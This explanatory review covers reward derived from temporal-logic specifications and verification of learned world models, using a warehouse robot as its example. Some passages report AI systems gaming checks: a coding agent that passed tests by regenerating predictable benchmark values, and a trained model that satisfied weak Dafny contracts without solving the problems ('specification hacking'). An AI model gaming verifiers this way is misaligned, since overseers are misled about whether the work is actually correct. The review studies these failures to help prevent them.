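# Deriving reward from formal specifications and checking constraints in learned world models

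## What is being proposed, and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In formal verification, computer scientists try to prove that a system meets a precisely written requirement, or to find a case in which it does not. Researchers have been trying for some years to combine the two, hoping to build agents that learn from experience and also have a mathematical guarantee about their behaviour.

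One way of joining them is to compute the agent's reward from a formal statement of the task, and to have the agent learn a model of its surroundings that a verification program can check against the same statement. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) is a research agenda that gives the clearest version of this idea. It adds that the agent should keep measuring how wrong its model is, and should build new models when it meets something unfamiliar. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a related family of systems made of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* sets out a related programme, under which the British research funder ARIA pays for modelling and verification tools.

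Delgrange's paper is a vision paper and reports no experiments. It won the Blue Sky Ideas track award at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. In an interview about the award, Robohub's *#AAMAS2026 blue sky award winner* (2026), Delgrange says that pieces of the design already exist but that combining them all into an efficient agent remains a research problem. Evidence for the design therefore has to come from work on its separate parts.

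### The vocabulary, with a warehouse robot

Delgrange illustrates the agenda with a robot that delivers packages in a busy warehouse. The numbers here are invented to make the example easier to reason about. The robot carries one package per trip and can take either of two routes. The main corridor takes 20 steps, and 2 per cent of trips through it end in a collision. The shortcut takes 10 steps, but forklifts use it, and 15 per cent of trips end in a collision. All other trips end in a delivery. The robot has hardly ever driven through the shortcut, so it has too little data to estimate the 15 per cent.

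The standard mathematical description of such a situation is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (where the robot is, whether it holds the package, where the forklifts are), a set of actions (forward, left, stop), an initial state, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything that matters for the future. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. "Always take the corridor" is a policy, and so is a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands.

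A reinforcement learner looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on delivery is worth 0.99²⁰, about 0.82, via the corridor and 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90, via the shortcut, before accounting for collisions.

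The robot does not know the transition function, but it can use its sensors and a record of past trips to learn a world model, which predicts what follows from an action. Predicting every pixel of every future camera image is rarely practical, so most such models predict a compressed description called the latent state. A learned function called an encoder computes this state from the observations. A latent state might amount to "a third of the way down the corridor, package on board". Compression can discard irrelevant details, such as the colour of the floor, but it is dangerous if it also discards the presence of a forklift. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that affects which action is safe.

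A specification is a statement, in a formal language, of which sequences of events are acceptable. The robot's is "no collision until delivered". In linear temporal logic (LTL), a language that adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, one writes it

¬collision U delivered

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the exact meaning of the operator: the left side must hold at every moment until the right side becomes true, and the right side must at some point become true. A robot that stays parked for ever therefore violates the specification, although it never hits anything. Delgrange's own wording, "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions", is slightly stricter, since it also rules out a collision after the delivery.

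The formula contains only the words "collision" and "delivered", while the robot's states consist of positions, speeds and images. A labelling function connects the two by mapping each state to the set of basic facts that hold there. The label is {collision} if the bumper is touching a shelf, {delivered} if the package is on the right bench, and the empty set for most of the journey. Verification on latent states requires the compression to preserve these labels. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) assumes that each original state has the same label as the latent state that represents it.

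The satisfaction probability of a fixed policy is the probability that a run meets the specification, here 0.98 for the corridor and 0.85 for the shortcut. A verifier is a program that decides whether, or how probably, a model, a policy or another program meets a specification. The most relevant kind is the probabilistic model checker, which can compute these probabilities. For the robot's formula, it assigns the value 1 to every delivered state, and 0 to every collision state and every state from which delivery is impossible. It then sets the value of each remaining state equal to the average of its successors' values, weighted by their probabilities, and solves the resulting equations. If the collision risk is the same at every step of a route, it is about 0.001 per step in the corridor and about 0.016 in the shortcut, and solving the equations gives 0.98 and 0.85. Model checkers for yes-or-no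 questions can also return a counterexample, a concrete sequence of steps that breaks the specification.

### Learning a policy and constructing one

A great advantage of reinforcement learning is that nobody needs to write down how the warehouse works. Its weakness is the reward. Suppose a designer chooses values that look sensible: 50 points for a delivery, minus 20 for a collision and minus 1 for every step of the whole route, even when a trip ends early. The corridor then scores 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 20 − 20 = 28.6 points on average, and the shortcut scores 0.85 × 50 − 0.15 × 20 − 10 = 29.5. A learner that is working correctly and finds the optimum will therefore use the shortcut and crash on about one trip in seven. The corridor scores higher only if the delivery bonus and the collision penalty together exceed about 77 times the deduction per step, and the designer cannot work out that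 threshold without knowing the two collision probabilities.

In practice, designers adjust the numbers after watching the robot crash. Delgrange objects that this takes extensive engineering and leaves the result open to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward by means the designer did not intend. Deep neural networks make reinforcement learning work on camera images and other large inputs, but the convergence proofs for simpler learners do not apply to them.

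Reactive synthesis instead constructs a system directly from its specification. Alonzo Church posed the field's founding question in the early 1960s when he asked whether an algorithm can take a logical specification and construct a machine that satisfies it for every input. Later work extended the approach from circuits to robot controllers and to probabilistic environments. The user supplies a model of the environment and a specification, and the algorithm returns a policy that is correct by construction. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes mobile robots in offices and care homes whose control software repeatedly solves these synthesis problems as the map changes, and underwater vehicles whose synthesised policies outperformed hand-designed ones in a real trial.

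Given the figures 0.02 and 0.15, a synthesis algorithm that maximises satisfaction probability picks the corridor directly, with no points to tune. The algorithm needs these figures, and it also needs a model small enough to explore. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol on models with more than 10¹⁰ states, which was feasible because the protocol is very regular. A warehouse seen through a camera has vastly more possible states and no comparable regularity. Delgrange wants the learner to supply the missing model in a form that the synthesis algorithm can use.

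### How the parts are meant to work together

First, a person writes the specification as a formula, or a language model proposes one from experience. A translation procedure then converts the formula into a reward. The learner receives the reward and the verifier receives the formula, so both work from the same description of the task. Delgrange notes that learning with ordinary LTL objectives is generally intractable, and favours logics that discount the future, which have learning algorithms with guarantees.

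While it maximises this reward, the agent also learns an encoder and a world model, and it learns its policy directly on the latent states. It needs to be able to simulate trips, but it does not need the warehouse's transition probabilities in explicit form. The verifier checks the world model and the current policy during training as well as at the end, and the result determines what the learner does next. If the satisfaction probability has fallen too close to the permitted minimum, the system can reject the latest policy change, send the robot to gather data where the uncertainty lies, or refine the model.

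None of this is useful if the world model is wrong, so another component estimates the abstraction error, the distance between the model's behaviour and the real environment's. Delgrange wants these estimates to be local to particular regions of the warehouse and to be updated as new data arrive. The verifier needs them to determine whether its result is reliable, and the planner should use them to look fewer steps ahead where the model is poor. A certificate therefore combines two claims, that the policy meets the specification in the learned model and that the model is accurate enough along the routes the policy uses.

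The shortcut shows why both halves matter. After training mostly in the corridor, the robot's model may predict that the shortcut is safe because the robot met no forklift on its few trips through it. The policy will come to favour the shortcut, which is ten steps shorter, and a verifier that checked only the model would approve it. In Delgrange's design, the error estimate for the shortcut is large, so the verifier marks the route as uncertified, and the robot keeps to the corridor until it has collected enough data to determine whether the shortcut is safe.

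The most speculative part deals with situations that the world model does not cover at all, such as a blocked corridor. A language model uses human instructions and the robot's latest observations to propose a revised specification or break the task into smaller ones. It then writes a small world model of the new situation as a short program in the input language of a model checker such as PRISM or Storm. The verifier checks the program and returns any counterexample or inconsistency, and the language model revises its draft. Once a draft passes, the agent uses it to derive a policy for one of the smaller tasks, executes the policy, collects new observations and begins again. Delgrange also suggests using the verifier's results as a reward for training the language model to write better programs.

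He concedes that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be too slow, and that errors may grow as the specification drifts. The last seems the most serious, because a language model allowed to rewrite both the specification and the model can make a check succeed by weakening either one.

In this scheme, the agent carries a world model from task to task. Delgrange calls it a foundation world model, and says in the Robohub interview that "foundation" refers more to reuse than to size. He compares the model to a map that records which areas someone has surveyed as well as where the roads go.

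### Why not train first and verify afterwards

Most work on verifying learned policies follows a simpler order, training the policy first and verifying it afterwards. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes how a solver takes the trained policy and a safety property and returns a counterexample, a guarantee or a list of unsafe regions. Delgrange calls this approach "conceptually unsatisfactory and computationally brittle" for agents in changing environments. His criticism also applies to his own earlier work, in which he and his colleagues distilled trained policies into small discrete models and verified those models.

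Verifying a trained network is hard partly for computational reasons. The network was not designed to be easy to analyse, and deciding exactly whether it can choose an unsafe action somewhere in a region of inputs is NP-hard, as Marzari and colleagues note. Even checking every decision this way would not be enough, because a policy can be robust at each step and still fail as small errors accumulate over a long trip. Analysing whole trips takes far more computation than analysing single decisions.

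*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) starts from a trained controller that has failed certification, and notes that the correction may be needed several time steps before the visible violation. *VESPA* (2026) alternates between verifying decision-tree policies and training them further on the regions where verification fails. On one control task, it took two rounds to reach the number of verified safe steps that a comparison method, Uninformed, reached in ten. On another, it produced a fully proven policy in 53 of 60 runs. It also found that a policy's average return does not indicate whether the policy is safe. These results support Delgrange's view that a verifier's feedback is valuable during learning. They also suggest that, on a fixed task, the older approach of training first and verifying afterwards can work quite well if a repair loop is added.

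The harder objection is that a certificate can go out of date, either because the robot keeps learning and its policy changes, or because the warehouse changes, as when a new forklift starts using a route. Where neither happens, a single thorough check at the end looks adequate. It also has an advantage that Delgrange does not discuss, which is that the learner has had no opportunity to optimise against the checker. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI coding agents, gives an example of such optimisation. An agent asked to speed up a data store achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test. It had found that the benchmark's values were predictable, and its program regenerated them on demand instead of storing them.

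### What a verifier's result refers to

In either order, the verifier examines a model, and its result is about that model. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) explains that verifying a computer chip relates two mathematical abstractions, one of the chip and one of what its designers intended, neither of which is the physical chip. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish the ways this can go wrong. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down, and the model gap is the difference between the modelled environment and the real one. A sound proof can close a third gap, between the written requirement and the program's behaviour inside the model, but it doesn't affect the other two. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can in general certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed.

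The forklifts in the robot's shortcut are a model gap that barely affects ordinary measures of accuracy. Suppose one trip in a thousand goes through the shortcut and the model puts the collision probability there at zero. The error on such a trip is 0.15, but the average over all trips is only 0.00015. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) analyses this general problem for regions that the training policy seldom visits. If the robot then switches to the shortcut, the average error rises a thousandfold even though the model hasn't changed. This is why the error estimate is tied to the policy being examined.

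This kind of calibration addresses only the model gap. If the labelling function counts contact with shelves and vehicles as a collision, but not a wheel running over a worker's foot, then a trip where this happens can still satisfy "no collision until delivered". A verifier will approve that trip even if its world model is perfectly accurate.

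## Writing the specification and testing whether it says what is meant

An error in the specification affects every later stage of Delgrange's design, because the reward and the verifier both start from the same formula. Whoever writes the formula has to choose a language and connect its terms to the robot's sensors, and can easily get either wrong.

### Choosing a language

Linear temporal logic is the usual starting point for robots. An LTL formula is true or false of an endless sequence of moments, where each moment is simply the set of basic facts that hold at that time. The operators nest, so short formulas can express fairly intricate orders. In an example from Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, a robot that visits street 5 must then keep out of a parking lot until it gets to house 4:

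always (street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4))

Deadlines are awkward to express in LTL because "delivered within 30 steps" takes thirty nested copies of the "next" operator. Metric temporal logic instead attaches a time interval to each operator. The requirements tool FRET, which Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) describe in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, produces metric temporal logic formulas from sentences in a restricted English.

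Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the intervals and replaces the basic facts with comparisons between a measured quantity and a threshold. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESTL*, give an example for a vehicle's transmission, with G for "always" and F for "eventually":

G[0,21] (velocity > 40 → F[1,4] (RPM < 2500))

Whenever velocity exceeds 40 during the next 21 time units, engine speed must be below 2500 at some moment one to four units later.

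The warehouse robot's task looks like this in LTL and in STL, if one step takes one time unit:

¬collision U delivered

(clearance > 0.2) U[0,30] (bench_distance < 0.1)

Here "clearance" is the distance in metres from the robot to the nearest obstacle, and "bench_distance" is the distance from the package to the right bench. The LTL version is short enough for a warehouse manager to check. If the sensors change, only the labelling function has to be updated. It also suits a finite world model whose states already carry labels. The STL version counts a near miss at 10 centimetres or a late delivery as a failure, but each number in it could be set wrongly. If the deadline were 15 steps instead of 30, the corridor, which takes 20, could never satisfy the formula, and a synthesis algorithm that maximises satisfaction probability would send the robot through the shortcut.

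Operators need care too, because papers define "until" differently. Fang and colleagues require the left side to still hold when the right side becomes true. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires it to hold only up to the moment before. If the bench counts as an obstacle, a robot that pulls up to it and delivers satisfies the STL formula under the *ReasonSTL* definition but violates it under Fang and colleagues' definition.

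An automaton can express the same requirements in the form of a diagram. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard construction that turns any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels one moment at a time and accepts a run if the machine can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. The robot's machine has three states: under way, done and failed. The label "collision" moves it from under way to failed, and the label "delivered" moves it to done, where it stays.

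Anyone who draws this machine has to decide what happens when "collision" and "delivered" occur at the same time. Under the LTL formula, the machine moves to done, because "until" does not forbid a collision at the moment of delivery. A robot that rams the bench while dropping off its package therefore satisfies ¬collision U delivered. Writing ¬collision U (delivered ∧ ¬collision) rules this out. Large automata are tedious to draw by hand, but verification and synthesis algorithms need them, and a reward machine is an automaton of this kind with rewards on its transitions.

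Contracts suit program code better than behaviour over time. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a "requires" clause gives the conditions on a method's inputs and an "ensures" clause gives the conditions its outputs must meet. The robot's route planner might require a map that contains the bench, and ensure that its route ends there and crosses no blocked cell. That contract covers only a single call to the planner, not forklifts that turn up afterwards. Contracts matter here mainly because they are used in many experiments on whether language models write good specifications or exploit bad ones.

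### From sensor readings to basic facts

In a real warehouse, the labelling function has to work from sensor readings. "Delivered" might hold when a scale under the bench registers the package's weight, and "collision" when a bumper switch closes. A designer can also keep the formula in LTL and put STL-style thresholds inside the labelling function, for instance by counting any laser reading below two centimetres as a collision.

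Suppose "collision" is detected by a switch on the front bumper, but forklifts in the shortcut usually hit the robot from the side, so the switch closes in only one in ten collisions there. If the robot drives on and delivers after an unregistered collision, the shortcut's collision probability in the labelled data is 0.015, below the corridor's 0.02. A reward that tracks the formula then favours the shortcut. A world model trained on the labels can predict them perfectly, and the verifier correctly computes a satisfaction probability of 0.985. The model's estimated error also stays small, because it is measured against the same labels. Collecting more data only increases confidence in the wrong answer. Finding the error requires comparing the labels with an independent record, such as the robot's repair log.

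False alarms penalise longer routes. Suppose the switch registers every real collision but also closes by mistake on 2 per cent of steps. A corridor trip takes twenty steps, so only 0.98²⁰ × 0.98, or about 65 per cent, of corridor trips count as successes. A trip through the shortcut takes ten steps, and 0.98¹⁰ × 0.85 gives about 69 per cent. The verifier therefore ranks the shortcut higher, even though it is more dangerous. This error is easy to notice because the robot reports a collision on about a third of its corridor trips.

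Badly chosen propositions cause problems even when the sensors are perfect. Newcomb and Ochoa found that language models often define separate propositions for an event and its opposite, such as a successful and an unsuccessful connection, instead of negating a single proposition. If the robot's specification treats "collision" and "clear" as independent propositions, a world model may contain states in which both are true or neither is.

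### Translating plain requirements into formulas

Few warehouse managers can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried to get language models to do it for them. For LTL, they usually count a translation as correct if a program such as Spot finds it logically equivalent to a reference formula. Newcomb and Ochoa judged theirs by hand. Results for some of the strongest general-purpose models vary widely:

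| Test | Language | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated formulas (Bayat and colleagues) | LTL | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% |
| Robot tasks with coloured regions (Bayat and colleagues) | LTL | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Nested tasks with coloured regions (Schön and colleagues) | LTL | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74% |
| Robot errands with numbered places (Schön and colleagues) | LTL | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% |
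| Commands for a mine rover (Schön and colleagues) | LTL | Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% |
| 15 requirements from software documents (Newcomb and Ochoa) | LTL | GPT 5.2 | 83% |
| DeepSTL (Ye and colleagues) | STL | Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% |
| STL-Bench, English, human judges (Ye and colleagues) | STL | Claude Opus 4.7 | 53% |

Much of the variation in accuracy comes from the range of formulas tested. A 2025 benchmark called VLTL reported accuracies of 95 to 100 per cent, but Bayat and colleagues point out that it contains only 43 formulas. Their own benchmark has 1,475 formulas, some with nine levels of nested temporal operators, and 5,900 English versions of them. Accuracy fell as the formula's automaton grew, and the length of the English sentence mattered much less. Some of the errors came from faulty paraphrases in the benchmark. Reviewers inspected the paraphrases that every model had got wrong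 and eventually rewrote 29 per cent of all paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by about ten percentage points.

Opus 4.7 did worst when it had to connect the logic to a concrete robot and its coloured regions. The later steps worked much better. Bayat and colleagues obtained a controller for 97 per cent of the correct translations that their synthesis program supports, and all of those controllers satisfied their formulas. The least reliable step in this pipeline was therefore translating English into logic. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap. Opus 5.5 reached 74 per cent on sentences that Schön and colleagues took from the same group's data, although their prompts and selection of sentences differ. GPT-6 Astra came within three points of Opus 5.5 on all three of their tests.

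The highest figure comes from the narrowest task, the mine rover, which accepts only commands that combine up to three instances of eleven patterns, over 36 fixed facts. Schön and colleagues' own translator takes advantage of such restrictions. It answers multiple-choice questions about the instruction (must the robot avoid some place, and which one?) and assembles the formula from the answers, rather than generating it as text. It scored 95 per cent on the rover commands and needed little more than a second for each on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Its formulas are always grammatical but can still be wrong. For a warehouse with a limited set of tasks, a fixed catalogue like this looks like a better choice than free translation. But even at 97 per cent accuracy, a specification with ten such requirements comes out entirely right only about three times in four, if errors are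 independent.

STL is harder because the numbers have to be right as well. Ye and colleagues' STL-Bench has 28,880 English and Chinese examples, and 73 per cent of them need a calculation, such as converting knots into metres per second. Opus 4.7 matched the reference formula on only 26 per cent of the English items. Human judges, who also accepted equivalent formulas, marked 53 per cent of its answers correct on a sample of 100. A model with 4 billion parameters, which Ye and colleagues trained to call tools for the arithmetic, also scored 53 per cent. Fang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning and reached 68 and 60 per cent exact matches on two older datasets, compared with 56 and 45 per cent for KGST, a 2025 system. In their examples, a model without this training translated "remains" as "eventually" instead of "always" and left out the condition that the car is in reverse gear.

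Some errors are easy to miss in a casual reading. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements permitted a manual override except under two conditions. The models often wrote that the override is permitted if neither condition holds, which does not prohibit it when either one does. Only 17 per cent of attempts were correct. Similarly, "you may use the shortcut except when forklifts are running" could become a formula that never forbids the shortcut.

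More training data may help. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses a corpus of 218,871 requirements from thirteen domains, paired with formulas, though Schön and colleagues note that instructions written by people are still scarce. But data cannot settle what an ambiguous sentence means. *LTLGuard* (2026) lists ambiguous requirements for which its formula differs from the expected one, and then somebody has to ask the user what they meant.

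### Testing the result

A formula can hold for a trivial reason, which verification researchers call vacuity. For example, the rule "always, if the robot is in the shortcut, its speed is below half a metre per second" holds for any robot that never enters the shortcut, however fast it drives. One can test for this by replacing the speed requirement with something impossible and running the verifier again. If the altered rule still holds, the robot never entered the shortcut, and the original result was no evidence about its speed there. Vacuity can also arise without an "if". The operator "weak until" (W) does not require its right side ever to become true, so a parked robot satisfies ¬collision W delivered without delivering anything.

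Bayat and colleagues add a user check before synthesis starts. Fixed rules translate the generated formula back into rather stiff English for the user to confirm. This should catch a wrong operator, but a user who never thought about ramming the bench will confirm a formula that allows it.

Concrete runs are better at revealing what people forgot. For the robot, the designer can write a few short label sequences, decide whether each is acceptable, and evaluate the formula on them. A delivery after 20 quiet steps should pass. A collision at step 8 followed by a delivery should fail, and so should parking forever. The original formula gets all of these right, but it wrongly accepts a run in which the robot delivers and hits the bench in the same step. The designer also has to decide whether to accept a delivery followed by a crash on the way back, which means choosing between this formula and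 Delgrange's stricter wording.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) automate such tests for program code. They gave language models a written requirement and a C program, without revealing whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification. To find out why some wrong programs passed, they turned each specification into a runtime check and ran the program on up to 40 test inputs. Some specifications were too weak to exclude the wrong outputs, and others reproduced the program's mistake. More elaborate prompting did not fully fix either problem. HoarePrompt, a method that reasons about the code in ordinary language, was better at predicting whether a program met its requirement.

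*AfterVibe* (2026) cites a study, VeriAct, in which specifications that Dafny's verifier accepted often had the wrong meaning. It also cites the benchmark Verus-SpecGym, where running specifications on examples caught errors that language-model judges missed. Another way to measure a specification's strength is to count the known bugs it catches. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that on hundreds of real bugs in Java projects, output conditions written by language models caught one in eight.

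### SpecRL's altered outputs

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use tests of this kind as a training signal for a system that learns to write specifications for existing programs. A verifier can confirm that a specification permits everything the program does, which they call soundness, but a specification that permits everything is sound for any program. The verifier cannot confirm that the specification permits nothing beyond what the program does, which they call completeness.

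To estimate a specification's completeness, the system runs the program on inputs proposed by a language model and records the outputs. The language model then proposes plausible wrong outputs for the same inputs. Since the program is deterministic, it can never produce these incorrect input-output pairs, so a good specification should reject them.

Their running example is a method called Max, which returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The weak specification requires a non-empty array and ensures that the result is at least as large as every element. The strong one has no such requirement. It ensures that the result is at least as large as every element and also that, for a non-empty array, the result is one of the elements. Dafny can verify Max against either, given suitable hints about the loop. The altered outputs separate them:

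| Input | Observed output | Altered output | Weak specification | Strong specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The weak specification accepts the outputs 14 and 100 because they are at least as large as every element. Both specifications vacuously accept 99 for the empty array, the weak one because it applies only to non-empty arrays, and the strong one because it constrains only elements and an empty array has none. Adding a clause to the strong specification that requires −1 for an empty array would bring its score to four out of four.

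During training, a specification earns 0.05 if the system can extract it from the model's answer, another 0.15 if the program compiles with it and another 0.30 if it verifies. A specification that passes all three steps can earn up to 0.50 more, in proportion to the altered outputs it rejects. The weak specification for Max therefore earns 0.625 and the strong one 0.875. Openly vacuous clauses, such as "ensures true", earn nothing. Without that rule, the model would learn to write empty specifications, because one that verifies would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify earns 0.20.

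On a benchmark not used in training, the average rejection rate of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 18 to 24 per cent, and the share of its single attempts that verified nearly doubled, to 10 per cent. Both figures are still low. Both parts of the reward are also necessary. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verification in a smaller model, its rejection rate rose from 22 to 29 per cent, but fewer of its specifications verified than before reinforcement learning.

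Published specifications can be just as weak. The reference contract for one search method in the data required only that a matching item exist if the method reports a find. A method that always reports failure satisfies this contract. When tested on eight altered outputs, the contract rejected two.

SpecRL's tests measure how closely a specification fits the program, and the program may be wrong. If Max had a bug and returned the smallest element, the tests could treat 5 as an impossible output for the array above and reward a specification for rejecting it. The same problem limits the use of such tests for the robot. One can take a recorded trip, insert a collision at step 12 or delete the delivery, and check that the formula rejects the altered run. But a person first has to judge the recorded trips, because 15 per cent of the robot's observed trips in the shortcut include a collision.

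### Training on the verifier's verdict

Weak specifications become more dangerous when a learner optimises against them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis from May, provides an example. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 618 programming problems. Each had an English description, a fixed Dafny contract and an empty method body for the model to fill in. The model made eight attempts at each problem and learned from their relative rewards. An attempt received a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Attempts that changed the contract or switched off the verifier also received 0.

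On 265 held-out problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581, then fell to 0.539 while the reward on the training problems kept rising to 0.752. These averages can overstate the share of programs that verified, because the reward gives partial credit for compiling. At most 2.2 per cent of the programs verified before training, and between 53 and 58 per cent did at the peak.

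The gain is impressive only if the programs solved the problems. Tan examined the five held-out problems for which the system had logged the model's answers, and found programs that satisfied their contracts without solving the problems. In one problem, about packing cowbells into boxes, the contract required only that the result be zero or more, and the model's program returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the contract mentioned a helper function that already computed the answer, and the program called it. The model also increasingly used stock templates that compile but don't verify, which the 0.1 reward encourages. The safeguards against cheating found nothing because the contracts were intact and the verifier was on. Tan calls this specification hacking. Five problems are too few to estimate how much of the 58 per cent it accounts for.

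The cowbell program is wrong, while the farm program is correct, but the model learned nothing about programming from writing it. Testing the contracts against mutated outputs, as SpecRL does, would expose the cowbell contract because it accepts every positive number. The same test would not catch the farm contract, which rejects every wrong answer, so leaked solutions need a separate check.

To fix this, Tan filtered the problems. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each one from 0 to 3 on how faithful the contract was to the description, how much of the solution the contract leaked and how difficult the problem was. Tan kept problems with a faithfulness of at least 2, a difficulty of at least 1 and little leakage. Of 2,334 problems from a wider benchmark, 1,149 passed, but only 196 of the 677 from the source used in the first experiment did. This filter depends entirely on a language model's judgement.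 If the Verus-SpecGym result holds here too, running the contracts on examples would catch some errors the filter missed.

Training on the filtered problems went much less well. The average held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097. A model whose programs all compiled but failed verification would earn 0.1, so the model could have earned the final reward without producing any verified programs. Tan's abstract reports this reward as a verified pass rate of 9.7 per cent, which is the highest rate consistent with it.

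In a further experiment, a model with 30 billion parameters had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the verifier's error messages between attempts. The share of held-out problems it solved rose from 5.4 per cent to 31.1 per cent. The abstract compares this with the 9.7 per cent, but the model, the number of attempts and the measure all differ, so 5.4 per cent is the fairer baseline. The error messages seem to have helped little on later attempts, since 87 of the 90 logged held-out successes came on the first try.

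Tan's model found ways around the task even though it could not change the contract. The risk is greater in Delgrange's loop, where the language model rewarded by the verifier may also propose the specification. Before any reward depends on a new specification, a person would have to approve it, or it would have to be checked against a set of example runs that the model cannot edit.

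## Turning the specification into a reward

A reinforcement learner needs a numerical reward after every step, but a temporal logic formula is only true or false of a whole run. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to turn a formula into rewards. A program translates the formula into an automaton, runs the automaton alongside the environment, attaches rewards to the transitions of the combined system, and applies an ordinary learning algorithm to the result. Translating the formula is routine, but choosing the rewards is difficult because a reward derived from the right formula can still make the wrong policy optimal.

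### The automaton and the product

Adding a number to each transition of the warehouse robot's three-state automaton turns it into a reward machine. The one below uses the formula ¬collision U (delivered ∧ ¬collision), so colliding with the bench counts as a failure.

| Current state | Label of the new situation | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| under way | empty | under way | 0 |
| under way | delivered, no collision | done | 1 |
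| under way | collision | failed | 0 |
| done or failed | anything | unchanged | 0 |

Each run receives a reward of 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. Without discounting, a policy's expected reward is therefore the probability that its run satisfies the formula, which is 0.98 for the corridor and 0.85 for the shortcut.

The robot's position alone is not enough to predict this reward. Suppose the robot clips a shelf at step 8 and drives on. At step 12 it may be in exactly the same place, with the same package, as a robot that has hit nothing, but only the other robot can still earn the 1. The standard remedy is the product, a larger MDP in which every state is a pair (s, u) of a warehouse state and an automaton state. Its transition probabilities are

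P((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = P(s, a, s′) if the label of s′ moves the automaton from u to u′, and 0 otherwise.

In the product, the reward depends only on the current transition, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The learner doesn't need to know P, because it can take a step in the warehouse or a simulator, read the label and update the automaton's state. A probabilistic model checker builds the same product when it computes a satisfaction probability, so the same formula can be used for both learning and verification.

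### Tasks that never finish

The robot's task ends, so a finite run can show whether the robot completed it. But no finite run can prove that the robot meets a requirement such as "always eventually return to the charger", because the robot may later stop returning. An automaton that reads only finite sequences therefore cannot express this requirement, but a Büchi automaton can, because it accepts the infinite runs that keep returning to an accepting state.

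Shah (2026), in the Berkeley doctoral thesis *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback*, uses a variant called a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. It has "jump" transitions that read no label, which the product offers to the agent as additional actions. Jumps are useful for requirements such as "from some point on, stay in the loading zone forever", which a deterministic Büchi automaton cannot express because the labels don't show when the robot has entered the zone for good. By taking a jump, the policy commits to staying in the zone from that moment on, and the run fails if the robot later leaves.

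The natural reward is 1 for every visit to an accepting state. A successful run then collects an infinite total. Discounting future rewards is the usual way to keep the total finite, but it causes problems even for the robot's simple delivery.

### How a discount can reverse the ranking

With a discount factor γ, the three-state machine's discounted reward averages 0.98 × γ²⁰ via the corridor and 0.85 × γ¹⁰ via the shortcut.

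| Discount factor | Corridor | Shortcut | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.980 | 0.850 | corridor |
| 0.99 | 0.802 | 0.769 | corridor |
| 0.98 | 0.654 | 0.694 | shortcut |

The ranking flips where γ¹⁰ = 0.85 / 0.98, at a γ of about 0.986. Both 0.98 and 0.99 look like reasonable settings, and neither the formula nor the automaton gives a reason to choose one over the other. At 0.98, a learner that finds the optimal policy will take the route that crashes on 15 per cent of trips.

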